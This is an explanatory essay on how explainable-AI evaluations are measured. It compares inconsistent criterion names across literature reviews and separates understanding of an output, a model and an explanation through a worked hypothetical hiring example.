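# What explainable-AI evaluations measure: inconsistent terms, and understanding of the output, the model and the explanation

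## What is evaluated when an AI system is explained

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. The need for it comes mostly from machine learning. A deep neural network makes decisions using millions of numerical parameters set during training, rather than rules written by people. Someone who reads those parameters learns almost nothing about why the network rejected one loan application and approved another. Some XAI researchers build models that a person can follow directly, such as small decision trees. Others keep the complicated model and write a second program that extracts information about it, such as a list of the inputs that most influenced a decision.

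Bad explanations of AI systems can do harm. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation methods, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) cite findings that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without looking at the explanation closely. They also note that two explanation methods can give conflicting accounts of the same prediction by the same model. Researchers therefore evaluate explanations, using questionnaires, experiments and calculations. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on the calculations alone. These evaluations may not all measure the same thing.

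### A hiring system and the people around it

*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that helps a company hire. The system ranks applicants using application data, such as résumés and the results of cognitive ability tests. A hiring manager uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. An applicant called April comes tenth, and the company rejects her. An external auditor, Sam, has to establish whether the system meets a particular standard of fairness, and a developer wants to improve the system.

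Suppose the company gives April a feature attribution, an explanation that assigns each part of her application a score for its importance to her rank. An evaluator could now ask about five different things. One is the output, a single result for a single input: April's tenth place. Behind it stands the model, the trained system that turns any application into a rank, including applications that nobody has sent yet. The explanation method is the program that computed the scores, and the explanation is the list of scores that April reads. Last comes whatever April understands after reading it. (Her rejection is strictly a sixth thing, since the manager made that decision with the ranking in hand. An explanation of the rank leaves the manager's part out.)

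The people in the example need to understand different things. April wants to know why she was ranked where she was, and whether a protected attribute such as her sex affected her ranking. If the company is to hold the manager accountable, the manager needs to know how the system uses information about applicants in general. Sam must assess statistical properties of the system's behaviour and predict whether future rankings will meet the same standard. The developer needs to know how the code produces a ranking. April's question concerns an output and the other three concern the model, so an explanation that fully answers April's question might be almost useless to Sam.

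The quality of an explanation also does not establish the quality of the model. Suppose April's attribution gives a high score to her postcode. The model may really rely on postcodes, in which case the model is at fault and the method has worked correctly. Or the model may ignore them, in which case the method has made an error. Neither April nor an expert could tell which from the list. Dembinsky and colleagues make this point about heatmaps, which highlight the regions of an image on which a classification supposedly rested. A heatmap can look sensible even when the model is flawed, because a faulty method can hide the flaw. They therefore distinguish fidelity, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from plausibility, how well it agrees with what people expect.

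### Explanandum and explanans

*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) builds a vocabulary for XAI around two Latin terms from the philosophy of science. The explanandum is the thing that needs explaining, and the explanans is the information that explains it. Palacio and colleagues reserve the word "explanation" for the process that leads from one to the other, and "interpretation" for the step in which someone assigns meaning to the result. Dembinsky and colleagues adopted this scheme. In their example, the explanandum is a neural network's classification of an image, the explanation is an algorithm called GradCAM, and the explanans is the heatmap it produces. Most people would call the heatmap the explanation, so the two usages are easy to confuse.

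| In April's case | Plain term | Term in Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Her tenth place | Output | Explanandum |
| The trained ranking system | Model | Explanandum |
| The program that scores her application | Explanation method | Explanation |
| The list of scores she reads | Explanation | Explanans |
| What she gathers from the list | Understanding | Result of interpretation |

The first two rows share a term, which is a weakness of the scheme. *Unifying VXAI* usually defines the explanandum as "a model or a model's decision" in its running text, but as "a model and its prediction" in the box that summarizes its definitions. DFKI's *Terminology & Notation*, the definitions page on the project's website, defines it as a triple of model, input and label. This last definition suits April's case, but Sam's question has no single input, so it is hard to see how it would fit.

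*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) traces much of the confusion in XAI to an unclear explanandum, the thing being explained. It also distinguishes explaining a model's prediction from explaining the thing in the world that the model tries to predict. In the hiring case, an attribution could correctly explain why the model ranks April tenth and still mislead people about what makes someone good at the job.

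### From explanation to goal

Companies and regulators want explanations as a means to other goals, such as fairness, safety or well-placed trust. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) sets out, as a hypothesis, the usual account of how explanations serve these goals. In this account, a user begins with some instruction and forms a mental model of the system, which is their understanding of how it works. Explanations that are good and satisfy the user help to correct the mental model. A better mental model then helps the user trust the system to the right degree and perform better with it.

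Each step needs its own measure. Hoffman and colleagues measure the goodness of an explanation separately from users' satisfaction with it. Independent researchers judge goodness from a checklist, and users rate their satisfaction after working with the system. The later journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), warns that a person may feel satisfied while their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. It also reprints the diagram of the chain, which is still useful for showing where to measure, although the paper calls it "deficient for a variety of reasons" as a psychological model.

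Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, extend the chain beyond the user. In their version, an explanation method provides information that helps a person understand the system, and that understanding helps the person get what they want from it. The person may be a user like the hiring manager, a developer, a regulator, the company that deploys the system, or someone affected by its outputs, like April. Circumstances affect these links, so a reader who is in a hurry or lacks technical training may get nothing from information that an expert finds clear.

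The last link needs care because a system can satisfy a demand for fairness in two ways: substantially, meaning that it is fair, or epistemically, meaning that someone can tell whether it is. Explanations contribute directly to the second. If Sam reads them, understands the model and concludes that it discriminates, the explanations have worked, even though the rankings will stay unfair until someone repairs the model. A study that judged explanations only by the fairness of the rankings would count this as a failure.

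Goals can also conflict. Langer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which extra information about an automated personnel selection system made it seem more transparent to participants but less acceptable. When they surveyed the literature, they found little evidence for the chain as a whole. Their table lists 31 sources that connect XAI with fairness without investigating the connection empirically, and three that did investigate it.

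### Criteria and metrics

A criterion is a quality that an evaluator wants to assess, such as fidelity. Many authors call a criterion a "property" or "desideratum". A metric is a procedure that turns the criterion into a number, and one criterion can have many metrics.

To test the fidelity of April's attribution, an evaluator could blank out the parts of her application with the highest scores and see whether her rank changes. If it hardly does, the scores were probably wrong about what mattered. Stumpf, Teso and Daly describe this kind of masking in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a research seminar, and point out that it works only for explanations that score features. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing models, describes another strategy, which is to apply the method to a model that people can read directly,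 such as a logistic regression, and compare the explanation with the model's weights. Both evaluators would call their result "fidelity", but the first result is about an explanation of the company's model and the second is about how the method behaves on a much simpler one, so a method could easily do well on the second test and badly on the first.

Dembinsky and colleagues sort the metrics they found into 41 groups and relate these to seven criteria: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. They observe that most metrics assess an explanation method through the explanations it produces. This is almost unavoidable, but it means that any judgment of the method is inferred from a sample of its explanations. Criteria and metrics are also easy to confuse. On the project's website, DFKI uses "metrics" for the evaluation criteria and "measures" for ordinary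 scoring functions such as accuracy.

Criteria also differ in what they apply to. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) sorts criteria and goals by whether they constrain the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation, the human or the institution. It assigns fairness mainly to the system, trust to the human and accountability to the institution. Robustness appears twice in its table, once for the AI system and once for XAI, because the word covers two separate requirements. The scheme is more detailed than most, but like them it puts the output and the model under one heading.

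### Who takes part in an evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed dividing evaluations into three kinds, and reviewers of the field still widely use this division. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task. For example, hiring managers might choose among actual applicants, some managers with explanations and some without, while researchers check whether the explanations improve their choices. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a comparison with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other people do the same task. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but gives them a simpler task, so that laypeople can take part and the experiment costs less. Functionally grounded (or functional) evaluation has no participants. The researcher computes a proxy for quality, such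 as how few features a model uses. Ideally, earlier experiments with people have validated the proxy.

These categories describe who takes part and what kind of task they do, but not what the researcher measures. Two of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of human-grounded evaluation measure different things. In a forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one, which measures their opinion of the explanations. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct, which tests how well they understand the model. The two experiments could rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

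Later work sometimes distinguishes human-grounded from functional evaluation by what each measures. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* presents human-grounded evaluation as a test of usefulness to people and functional evaluation as a check on how well the explanation reflects the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original division is less neat. One of their functional proxies, the number of features a model uses, stands in for ease of reading and has no bearing on whether an explanation is accurate. Dembinsky and colleagues deal only with functional evaluation, yet their criteria include plausibility and parsimony. The label "functional" on a results table therefore means that no people took part in the evaluation, but not necessarily that the numbers measure fidelity.

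Doshi-Velez and Kim also distinguish global interpretability, which means knowing what patterns are present in general, from local interpretability, which means knowing the reasons for a specific decision. This distinction comes closer to the object of measurement, the thing that a measure is about. They offer it as a hypothesis about how tasks differ. Hoffman and colleagues make the same distinction with the questions "How does it work?" and "What did it just do?", but in each case they define the user's goal as feeling satisfied at having achieved the understanding, and a user can feel this without understanding.

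### Unstable names and unstated objects

Two problems make results hard to compare. The first is that researchers use the names of the criteria inconsistently. Palacio and colleagues collected definitions of XAI's two central words. Under "interpretation" they quote a 2017 definition by Biran and Cotton, "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Under "explanation" they quote a nearly identical definition published a year later by Dam and colleagues. Langer and colleagues suspect that authors also use different terms for the same goal and the same term for different goals. Stumpf and colleagues report many definitions of fidelity, faithfulness and correctness, each of which leads to its own technical implementation.

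Many studies also never say what people understood, and definitions differ on what should be understood. For Biran and Cotton, the observer understands a decision, whereas Lakkaraju and colleagues, also in Palacio's table, define interpretability by how easy the explanation is to understand. Even a careful text can switch between what is being assessed. Stumpf and colleagues first define stability as the consistency of explanations for similar inputs or outputs, and a few lines later as the consistency of "a model's predictions and explanations". A model that ranked near-identical applicants very differently would fail the second definition but might pass the first if the explanations stayed similar.

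Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth, first author of the hiring example, discussed the two problems together in a talk at Dagstuhl Seminar 25142, held from March 30 to April 2, 2025, whose proceedings Stumpf and colleagues edited. Drawing on an unfinished review that had found nearly 250 proposed properties, he described synonymous and overlapping terms and proposed that evaluators pay attention to whether they are measuring understanding of the explanation, the output or the model. The two problems are related because even studies that agreed on the word "understanding" would not be comparable if one measured understanding of April's rank and the other measured understanding of the ranking system.

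Even the seminar's own report groups different objects of understanding together. It defines perceived understanding, which is how well people say they understand, to cover the model, the outputs and the explanations. Its definition of actual understanding, which researchers establish by testing people, covers the same three and the inputs. April could honestly say that she understands her list of scores and why she came tenth, but have no idea what the model would do with anyone else's application. Researchers could not tell from a single rating of perceived understanding which of these she had in mind.

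## What literature reviews show about the terms

Several research teams have reviewed the literature to count the criteria XAI uses, and their totals run from seven to nearly 250. The highest comes from Speith's unfinished review, which covers 160 publications according to the talk abstract that Stumpf and colleagues printed. The University of Bayreuth's list of his publications, *Veröffentlichungen "Speith, Timo"*, generated on 19 June 2026, doesn't include a finished version. (It does include a 2022 review with a similar title, but that one covers taxonomies of explanation methods.) Speith found synonymous and overlapping terms in this literature, so his total is probably closer to a count of names than of distinct qualities.

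Other teams merged the names before counting. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) collected terms from more than 70 surveys of the field and identified the synonyms among them. The best-known merged list is in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022). Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers published at twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers and kept 361. They took their criteria from conceptual writing about good explanations and used them to sort the evaluations in those 361 papers. The twelve criteria, known as Co-12, all begin with "Co": correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity, compactness, composition,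 confidence, context, coherence and controllability.

Dembinsky and colleagues, whose review appeared in a journal in January 2026, had trouble finding the literature because authors usually introduce a metric in a paper about a new explanation method, and there was "no unified vocabulary" to search for. They searched three databases in January 2025 and got 673 articles, but only six of these were among the 362 publications they included. They found 39 more by hand and the other 317 by following references backwards. They had designed the database search mainly to find other reviews, so the figure of six overstates the problem, but a researcher who relied on keywords alone would still have missed most of this literature.

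The 362 publications contained more than 400 metrics, which Dembinsky and colleagues sorted into 41 groups by similarity of procedure. Nine of the groups measure more than one of the seven criteria, at least in part. Far more groups measure fidelity than any other criterion, 18 directly and three partially.

Two further reviews cover experiments with people. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviews 77 user studies from 73 papers, selected from an initial 1,655. It excludes systems that work on images and studies that don't compare at least two conditions. It identifies 30 "components" that researchers had evaluated: 11 concern the explanation as users experience it, 17 concern working with the AI system, and two concern performance.

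Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They included images but required a real AI model, whereas Kim and colleagues also accepted experiments with mock-up systems. Their method for handling names was the strictest of all the reviews. They ignored the property names used in each study, read the questions or the task, and assigned the property whose definition matched. They began with a framework of 30 properties and ended with a table of 38.

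Comparing the definitions in these reviews turns up four different faults, and they do different amounts of damage.

### Two names for one criterion

Fidelity is the standard example of a property with several names. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three of them in the phrase "functional correctness metrics, also called faithfulness or fidelity". Nauta and colleagues define correctness as "how faithful the explanation is" to the model. Stumpf and colleagues define fidelity as the degree to which an explanation "accurately reflects the model's decision-making process". It is hard to think of an explanation that would meet one of these two definitions but not the other.

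Stumpf and colleagues find "faithfulness" misleading because it suggests belief or trust. Readers may take "correctness" to refer to the model's predictions, so Nauta and colleagues specify that they do not mean predictive accuracy. If the hiring model ranks April tenth when she should have come second, a correct explanation in their sense shows how the model arrived at tenth.

Synonyms like these mostly make searching slower. Anyone who knows the three words can search for all of them and treat the results as about the same quality. Synonyms do more harm inside a single framework, where they can make one finding look like two. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues say that properties within a framework should not overlap, but they define continuity as the extent to which "the function provides similar explanations for similar instances", and representativeness as the "similarity of explanation of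 similar but distinct instances". They list the same three studies under both. Perhaps they meant the first to apply to the explanation method and the second to the explanations it produces, since they put the two properties in different parts of their framework. But a researcher who found a correlation between continuity and representativeness in those three studies would have learned very little.

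### One name for two criteria

This fault is worse, because two results can look comparable when they are not. "Consistency" has at least two meanings. An evaluator could run the attribution method on April's application twice and check whether the two lists of scores match. Or the evaluator could check whether April gets the same list for a second model trained on the same data. Nauta and colleagues include versions of both requirements under consistency. They ask that "identical inputs should have identical explanations", and that explanations should be the same for "two models that give the same outputs for all inputs".

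Dembinsky and colleagues accept the requirement about repetition but reject the comparison between models. Two models can rank April tenth for different reasons. One might rely on her test results and the other on her postcode. A method with high fidelity should then produce two different lists, which would lower its score on a consistency measure that compares models, even though both lists are accurate.

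The two reviews are a little closer than this suggests. Nauta and colleagues apply their second requirement chiefly to methods that observe only a model's inputs and outputs. Such a method cannot distinguish two models that give the same output for every possible input, so it will meet the requirement as long as it gives the same result each time it runs. The reviews still disagree about models that match only on most inputs, as two models trained on the same data usually would, and about methods that examine a model's internal workings.

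"Stability" also has more than one meaning. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec use it both for explanations that change little when the input changes slightly and for explanations that do not vary at random when the input stays the same. Dembinsky and colleagues call the first property continuity and the second consistency. The developers of Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, use "robustness" for the response to small changes in the input. Belaid and colleagues, who built a benchmark, call that "stability" and use "fragility" for how explanations hold up under deliberate manipulation. Dembinsky and colleagues include manipulation in continuity, a term they chose partly to avoid confusion with the robustness of the model.

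Even they, after reading hundreds of papers to sort out the vocabulary, make a small mistake with the older terms. In their appendix, they report that three earlier works call this criterion stability, then a few pages later that the same three call it robustness. Their overview of other reviews gives "stability" for one of the three, so the earlier passage is probably right about at least that one.

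"Correctness" also means different things in computational evaluations and user studies. In the experiments that Kim and colleagues reviewed, participants judge correctness. Kim and colleagues therefore match it with what Nauta and colleagues call coherence, meaning agreement with what people already know and believe, rather than with Nauta's correctness. In the terms used here, it is plausibility rather than fidelity. If the hiring company reported that managers had rated its explanations highly for correctness, this would show that the managers found the lists believable, but the lists could still be wrong about the model.

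Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues distinguish these meanings, using "correctness" for agreement with the model's reasoning and "information correctness" for the amount of truth in the explanation. They list one study under correctness and eleven under information correctness. This imbalance makes sense in healthcare, where a doctor can judge whether a symptom indicates a disease but cannot see what the model did.

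#### Comprehensibility, understandability and interpretability

Terms for how easy an explanation is to understand are used the least consistently. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, one group of earlier works describes a comprehensible explanation as "similar to what a human expert would choose as the correct rationale", which is plausibility. Other frameworks use comprehensibility or interpretability mainly for explanations that are short and simple. April might easily understand a list of three scores and still find it absurd, so an explanation can be comprehensible in the second sense but not the first.

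"Understandability" can refer to the AI system or to the explanation. Kim and colleagues match the term as used in a 2022 taxonomy by Lopes and colleagues with the user's understanding of the AI system. In an earlier taxonomy by Mohseni and colleagues, understandability is listed with "usefulness, and sufficiency of details" as part of what makes an explanation valuable to users, so there the term refers to the explanation. Kim and colleagues themselves have separate components for understanding the explanation, the system and the interaction, and two more for how easy the explanation and the system are to understand. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues separate understanding of the system's outputs, of the explanation and of the model's behaviour.

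"Interpretability" has the widest range of meanings of the three terms. Nauta and colleagues treat it as a synonym for explainability to avoid excluding papers over terminology. Dembinsky and colleagues use it for the step in which a person assigns meaning to an explanation, but also as the heading for parsimony and plausibility, which they measure without human participants. They acknowledge this gap and describe parsimony as a proxy. A results table may leave out that qualification, so "high interpretability" in one may mean only that the explanations were short.

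### Criteria that partly overlap

Nauta and colleagues distinguish completeness from correctness: a correct explanation contains "nothing but the truth" and a complete one contains "the whole truth". Some earlier frameworks treat completeness as part of fidelity, and others define fidelity as capturing all of the information in the model, which is close to completeness alone. Another systematic review, *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods*, lists soundness, completeness and faithfulness among the properties that lack standard definitions.

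Dembinsky and colleagues merge correctness and completeness into fidelity. They argue that an explanation misrepresents the model whether it leaves out important features or includes irrelevant ones, and that in practice evaluators can hardly measure the two errors separately. But the merged term hides which error an explanation makes. Suppose the hiring model uses exactly four features: test results, experience, degree and postcode. An explanation that lists only the test results and the degree is correct, but it leaves out half of what the model used. An explanation that lists all four features and four more that the model ignores is complete but only half correct.

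| | Share of listed features that the model uses | Share of the model's features that are listed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists two of the four features | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% | 75% |
| Lists all four and four others | 4/8 = 50% | 4/4 = 100% | 75% |

The average is the same, but the explanations would mislead people in different ways. The auditor Sam would never learn from the short list that the model uses postcodes, while the long list might lead him to accuse the company of using information that had no effect on anyone's rank. Real evaluators seldom know which features a model uses, so Dembinsky and colleagues may well be right that the two errors are hard to measure separately. That is a reason to say that a fidelity score combines them, but not to treat them as the same criterion.

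In the healthcare review, completeness and sufficiency overlap more subtly. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues call an explanation complete if "all the causes that the model used to generate the prediction are present". Their definition of sufficiency begins almost the same way, with the extent to which "all the reasons that cause the decision were selected", but it also asks whether the reasons are enough to make a decision and whether "we need more information". These added questions are about the reader. A doctor might see every cause the model used and still want a blood test result that the model never had. The explanation would then be complete but insufficient for the doctor. Two of the three studies they list under completeness also appear under sufficiency.

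### A criterion confused with its metric

Dembinsky and colleagues define fidelity by whether an explanation reflects "the model's true reasoning". In their summary of a well-known 2018 review by Guidotti and colleagues, fidelity measures "how well the explanans [explanation] imitates the black box [model]". Imitation is easy to compute when the explanation is a surrogate, a small model that copies the outputs of the large one. The evaluator runs both models on the same inputs and counts how often their outputs agree.

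Agreement is a metric, and a surrogate can score well on it without reflecting the model's reasoning. Suppose the hiring model relies on postcodes, and postcodes in the region closely follow how long people stayed in education. A small decision tree that uses only years of education might agree with the model about 95 of every 100 applicants. If fidelity means reflecting the model's reasoning, that agreement is misleading evidence of fidelity. If fidelity simply means agreement, the tree is 95 per cent faithful by definition, and there is no reason to check whether it misses the model's use of postcodes. One could defend the second usage as a separate criterion, fidelity to the model's behaviour, but authors who use it should then say so, because the same word is also used for fidelity to the model's reasoning.

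Most metrics for surrogates measure output faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues list 34 references in their "output faithfulness" group and three in their "internal faithfulness" group.

Quantus mixes the levels in another way. Some of its categories, such as faithfulness and complexity, are criteria, but "randomization" is a procedure in which the evaluator replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones and checks that the explanations change. Dembinsky and colleagues count this as a metric for fidelity. A benchmark table with separate columns for faithfulness and randomization therefore appears to report two qualities, although both columns concern the same one.

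Conversely, a single metric sometimes serves different criteria. In Dembinsky and colleagues' collection, the group with the most references, 119, compares explanations with a known right answer. They mark it as measuring both fidelity and plausibility. Which of these it measures depends on where the right answer comes from. If researchers built the data so that only certain features could matter, a match is some evidence of fidelity. If people marked the features they would have used, a match shows that the explanation agrees with people, but the model may have used other features. Dembinsky and colleagues warn about this, and a truthful explanation of a badly trained model would do poorly on such a test.

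### The names side by side

The table below compares four of the reviews. The matches between Nauta and Dembinsky come from an appendix in which Dembinsky and colleagues compare their scheme with earlier ones, and most of the matches between Nauta and Kim come from a similar comparison by Kim and colleagues. The entries for Donoso-Guzmán are based on the wording of that review's definitions. "Broader" means that the term also covers something outside the row.

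| Quality | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the explanation contains is true of the model | Correctness | Fidelity (broader) | No match | Correctness |
| The explanation contains everything the model used | Completeness (broader) | Part of fidelity | No match; sufficiency is the users' opinion | Completeness; sufficiency overlaps |
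| Similar inputs get similar explanations | Continuity | Continuity (broader) | No match | Continuity; representativeness |
| The same input gets the same explanation again | Consistency (broader) | Consistency | No match | No match |
| The explanation is short | Compactness | Parsimony (broader) | Compactness, as users judge it | Size |
| The explanation fits what people expect | Coherence | Plausibility (broader) | Typicality; correctness, as users judge it | Information expectedness |
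| People understand the explanation | Part of context | No match | Understanding the explanation | Understanding explanation |
| People understand the model | No match | No match | Understanding the system (may include outputs) | Understanding model behaviour |

No row has an exact match in all four reviews. Some gaps follow from the reviews' scope, since Kim and colleagues covered only evaluations with users, and Dembinsky and colleagues covered only those that can be computed without users. The cells more likely to mislead readers are those that use the same word with different meanings. For example, "compactness" appears twice in one row, but Nauta and colleagues mean the size of the explanation, which a program can count, and Kim and colleagues mean whether users find it compact. Kim and colleagues therefore place their compactness under Nauta's "context", along with eight other components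 that include usefulness and trust in the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues, the only others who tried to translate "context", decided that plausibility covers most of it.

### A result that cannot be pooled

Kim and colleagues use two imaginary studies to show why inconsistent terms are a problem. Both studies test whether showing people the important features increases their trust in an AI system, but only one finds an increase. The difference might show, for instance, that explanations help experts but not beginners. But the two teams would very likely have defined and measured trust differently, and then nobody could tell whether the results differed because of the users or because of the questions they were asked.

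Their review also includes two studies, by Brdnik and colleagues and by Avetisyan and colleagues, that both used the explanation satisfaction scale Hoffman and colleagues published in 2018. The scale's nine items ask whether the explanation is satisfying, sufficient, complete and useful, but also about understanding the system and about its transparency. Brdnik and colleagues used eight of the items with a 5-point response scale, while Avetisyan and colleagues used five with a 7-point scale.

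The two results would be hard to combine in a meta-analysis, which pools the findings of several studies to get a more precise estimate. The different numbers of points are a minor problem, because statisticians can convert both scales to a common unit. The missing items are harder to deal with, because a change in the average of eight answers might come largely from an item that the other team never asked about, such as one on the transparency of the system. The pooled number would be labelled "explanation satisfaction", but it would mix opinions about the explanation with opinions about the system in proportions that differed between the studies.

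An analyst who had the answers to each item could still compare the two studies on the items they share. The original has only nine items, so a set of eight and a set of five must have at least four in common. With only the two averages, the comparison is impossible. A third study in the review is even harder to compare, because Schrills and Franke do not report which items or which rating scale they used.

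### How far to trust the counts

The totals fall from nearly 250 properties to twelve and then to seven, but the step from twelve to seven reflects choices about what to include and how to group it, so the smaller number is not in itself progress. Dembinsky and colleagues leave out four of the Co-12 criteria (composition, confidence, context and controllability), mostly because computation alone cannot measure them or because they concern how an explanation is presented. They merge six others into three: correctness and completeness become fidelity, compactness and covariate complexity become parsimony, and coherence and contrastivity become part of plausibility. They keep continuity and consistency, and add coverage, which is whether every input has an explanation, and efficiency, which concerns computing time and the range of models a method can handle. Nauta and colleagues had deliberately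 left out computing time because it does not directly affect the quality of an explanation. All of these decisions are defensible, but a team that made different ones could derive nine or fifteen criteria from the same papers.

Kim and colleagues often kept distinctions that other frameworks merge. They divide trust, a single criterion in other frameworks, into six components, including belief in the system's competence, belief in its benevolence, and its predictability, because the studies they reviewed had measured trust in those different ways. Merging the six would reduce their total from 30 components to 25 without changing anything about the studies.

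A review's counts also depend on how it selected papers. Kim and colleagues found that trust in the system was the most frequently evaluated component, in 46 of 77 studies, followed by understanding of the system, in 31. But they had searched for abstracts containing words such as "trust" and "understandable", and they acknowledge that this skewed the sample. Dembinsky and colleagues excluded papers that merely used an existing metric. The number of references for each metric in their collection therefore mostly reflects how many publications proposed a version of it, and is weak evidence of which metrics researchers use most.

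Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues classified studies by what they measured. This avoids being misled by names but relies on the judgment of the people classifying. As an example, they quote a study in which participants checked whether highlighted sentences "matched their expectations", and say they coded this as information correctness. Their final table lists the study under information expectedness instead, which may well be the better choice. Three researchers did the coding and met regularly to reach agreement. If they found it hard to separate truth from expectation, the distinction is unlikely to be clear in the studies themselves.

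Metrics that share a label also may not agree. Dembinsky and colleagues grouped metrics from their descriptions, without running them against one another, and left it to future research to find out when they agree and when they contradict each other. *Towards Quantifying Incompatibilities in Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions* gives reason to expect contradictions, because it reports that even different formulations of the same metric can lead to inconsistent conclusions. Two papers that both report high fidelity, and that a review files under the same heading, could therefore reach different conclusions about which of two explanation methods is better.

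## Understanding the output, the model and the explanation

Even if studies used consistent names, it could still be unclear what their participants had understood. Suppose a company replaces its ranking system with a very simple one. The new system gives each applicant 2 points per year of experience and 1 point per test mark, and invites anyone who scores at least 20. April has 4 years of experience and 9 marks, so she scores 8 + 9 = 17 and gets no invitation. With the rejection, the company sends her a bar chart of the points she got for experience and for the test.

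### Three objects and a question for each

Understanding an output can mean knowing what it stands for or knowing why the model produced it. April knows what her 17 stands for if she knows that it is a score, not her place in a ranking, and that the system invites people at 20. A researcher could check this by asking how many points she was short of an invitation. To know why the model produced the 17, she also has to know that 8 of the points came from her experience and 9 from her test. The researcher could check this by asking how many points the system gave her for experience. Someone could easily answer the first question but not the second.

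Understanding the model means knowing how it turns applications into decisions, including applications it has not yet processed. The test question therefore has to go beyond April. For example, we can ask whether the system will invite Ben, who has 7 years of experience and 5 marks. He scores 14 + 5 = 19, so it will not.

Understanding the explanation means knowing which bar in the chart belongs to experience, that the bars represent points, and that together they make up the score. A researcher could ask, "According to the chart, how many points did April get for experience?" The correct answer is the number the chart shows, even if the chart is inaccurate.

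This question is almost the same as the one about why April scored 17, and if the chart is accurate, both have the same answer. A participant who replies "8" has shown that she can read the chart. She is also right about the output, but only because the company gave her an accurate chart. The two answers differ when the chart is wrong, so a study that uses only accurate explanations cannot separate the two kinds of understanding in this way.

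According to Stumpf and colleagues, Sanneman and Shah adapted a framework from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Sanneman and Shah distinguish explanations of what a system did, why it did it, and what it will do next or would do in a similar situation. These correspond to what an output stands for, why the model produced it, and how the model behaves. The scheme has no level for understanding the explanation.

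### A correct reading of a false chart

Suppose a programming error swaps April's two contributions, so the chart shows 9 points for experience and 8 for the test. A reader who knows the threshold uses the chart to work out what each year and each mark seem to be worth, then estimates Ben's score.

| | April's application | True points | Points on the chart | Rate the reader infers | Reader's estimate for Ben | Ben's true points |
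|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 4 years | 8 | 9 | 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 per year | 7 × 2.25 = 15.75 | 14 |
| Test | 9 marks | 9 | 8 | 8 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.89 per mark | 5 × 0.89 ≈ 4.44 | 5 |
| Total | | 17 | 17 | | About 20.2 | 19 |

The reader predicts that Ben will be invited, but the system rejects him. The reader made no mistake with the chart or the arithmetic. They understood the explanation, but it led them to misunderstand the model. They also know what April's score of 17 stands for but are wrong about the reason for it. Adding up the bars would not expose the error, because they total 17 either way.

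A careless reader who mixes up the two bars on the false chart would read 8 for experience and 9 for the test, infer the true rates and correctly predict that Ben will score 19. This reader would fail a question about the chart but pass the question about Ben, while the careful reader would do the reverse. If one study tested readers on the chart and another tested them on Ben's score, and both reported "understanding", they would rank the two readers in opposite order.

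The careful reader's misunderstanding is also easy to miss. Take every combination of 0 to 10 whole years and 0 to 15 whole marks, which makes 176 possible applicants. The reader's wrong rates lead to the right decision for 170 of them. Ben is one of the six exceptions, all of whom score within two points of the threshold. If a researcher drew test cases at random from the 176, the reader would get about 97 per cent of them right on average and would seem to understand the model almost perfectly. Asking for scores instead of decisions would expose the wrong rates far more often. (Whether real participants behave like either reader is a question for experiments.)

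### One output without the model, and the reverse

Suppose the company corrects the chart. April now knows that she got 8 points for experience and 9 for the test, and that she needed 20. She understands her output, but she may still not understand the model, because the same chart fits several models. The system might give 2 points per year of experience, or it might give a flat 8 points to everyone with at least three years, in which case Ben would score 13. It might also add 5 points for a language certificate, which her chart leaves out because she doesn't have one. The reader who scaled the contributions proportionally assumed something about the model that the chart did not show, although it happens to be true of this system.

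An auditor like Sam therefore needs more than explanations of individual outputs. Stumpf and colleagues consider explanations of the whole system the most helpful for auditing, but say that an explanation of a single output can still alert an auditor to a problem.

By some philosophers' standards, April does not really know why she scored 17 unless she also knows what would have changed her score. Speith and colleagues cite Grimm, who connects understanding with the ability to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, and Hills, who includes the ability to draw conclusions about similar cases. On these views, understanding one output takes some knowledge of the model, at least for applications close to April's. The question "Would the system have invited April with 12 marks?" falls between understanding the output and understanding the model. It concerns April's rejection,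 but the answer (yes, because 8 + 12 = 20) depends on how the model treats an application she never sent. There may be no sharp boundary between the two, but researchers can report how far their test cases were from the case they explained.

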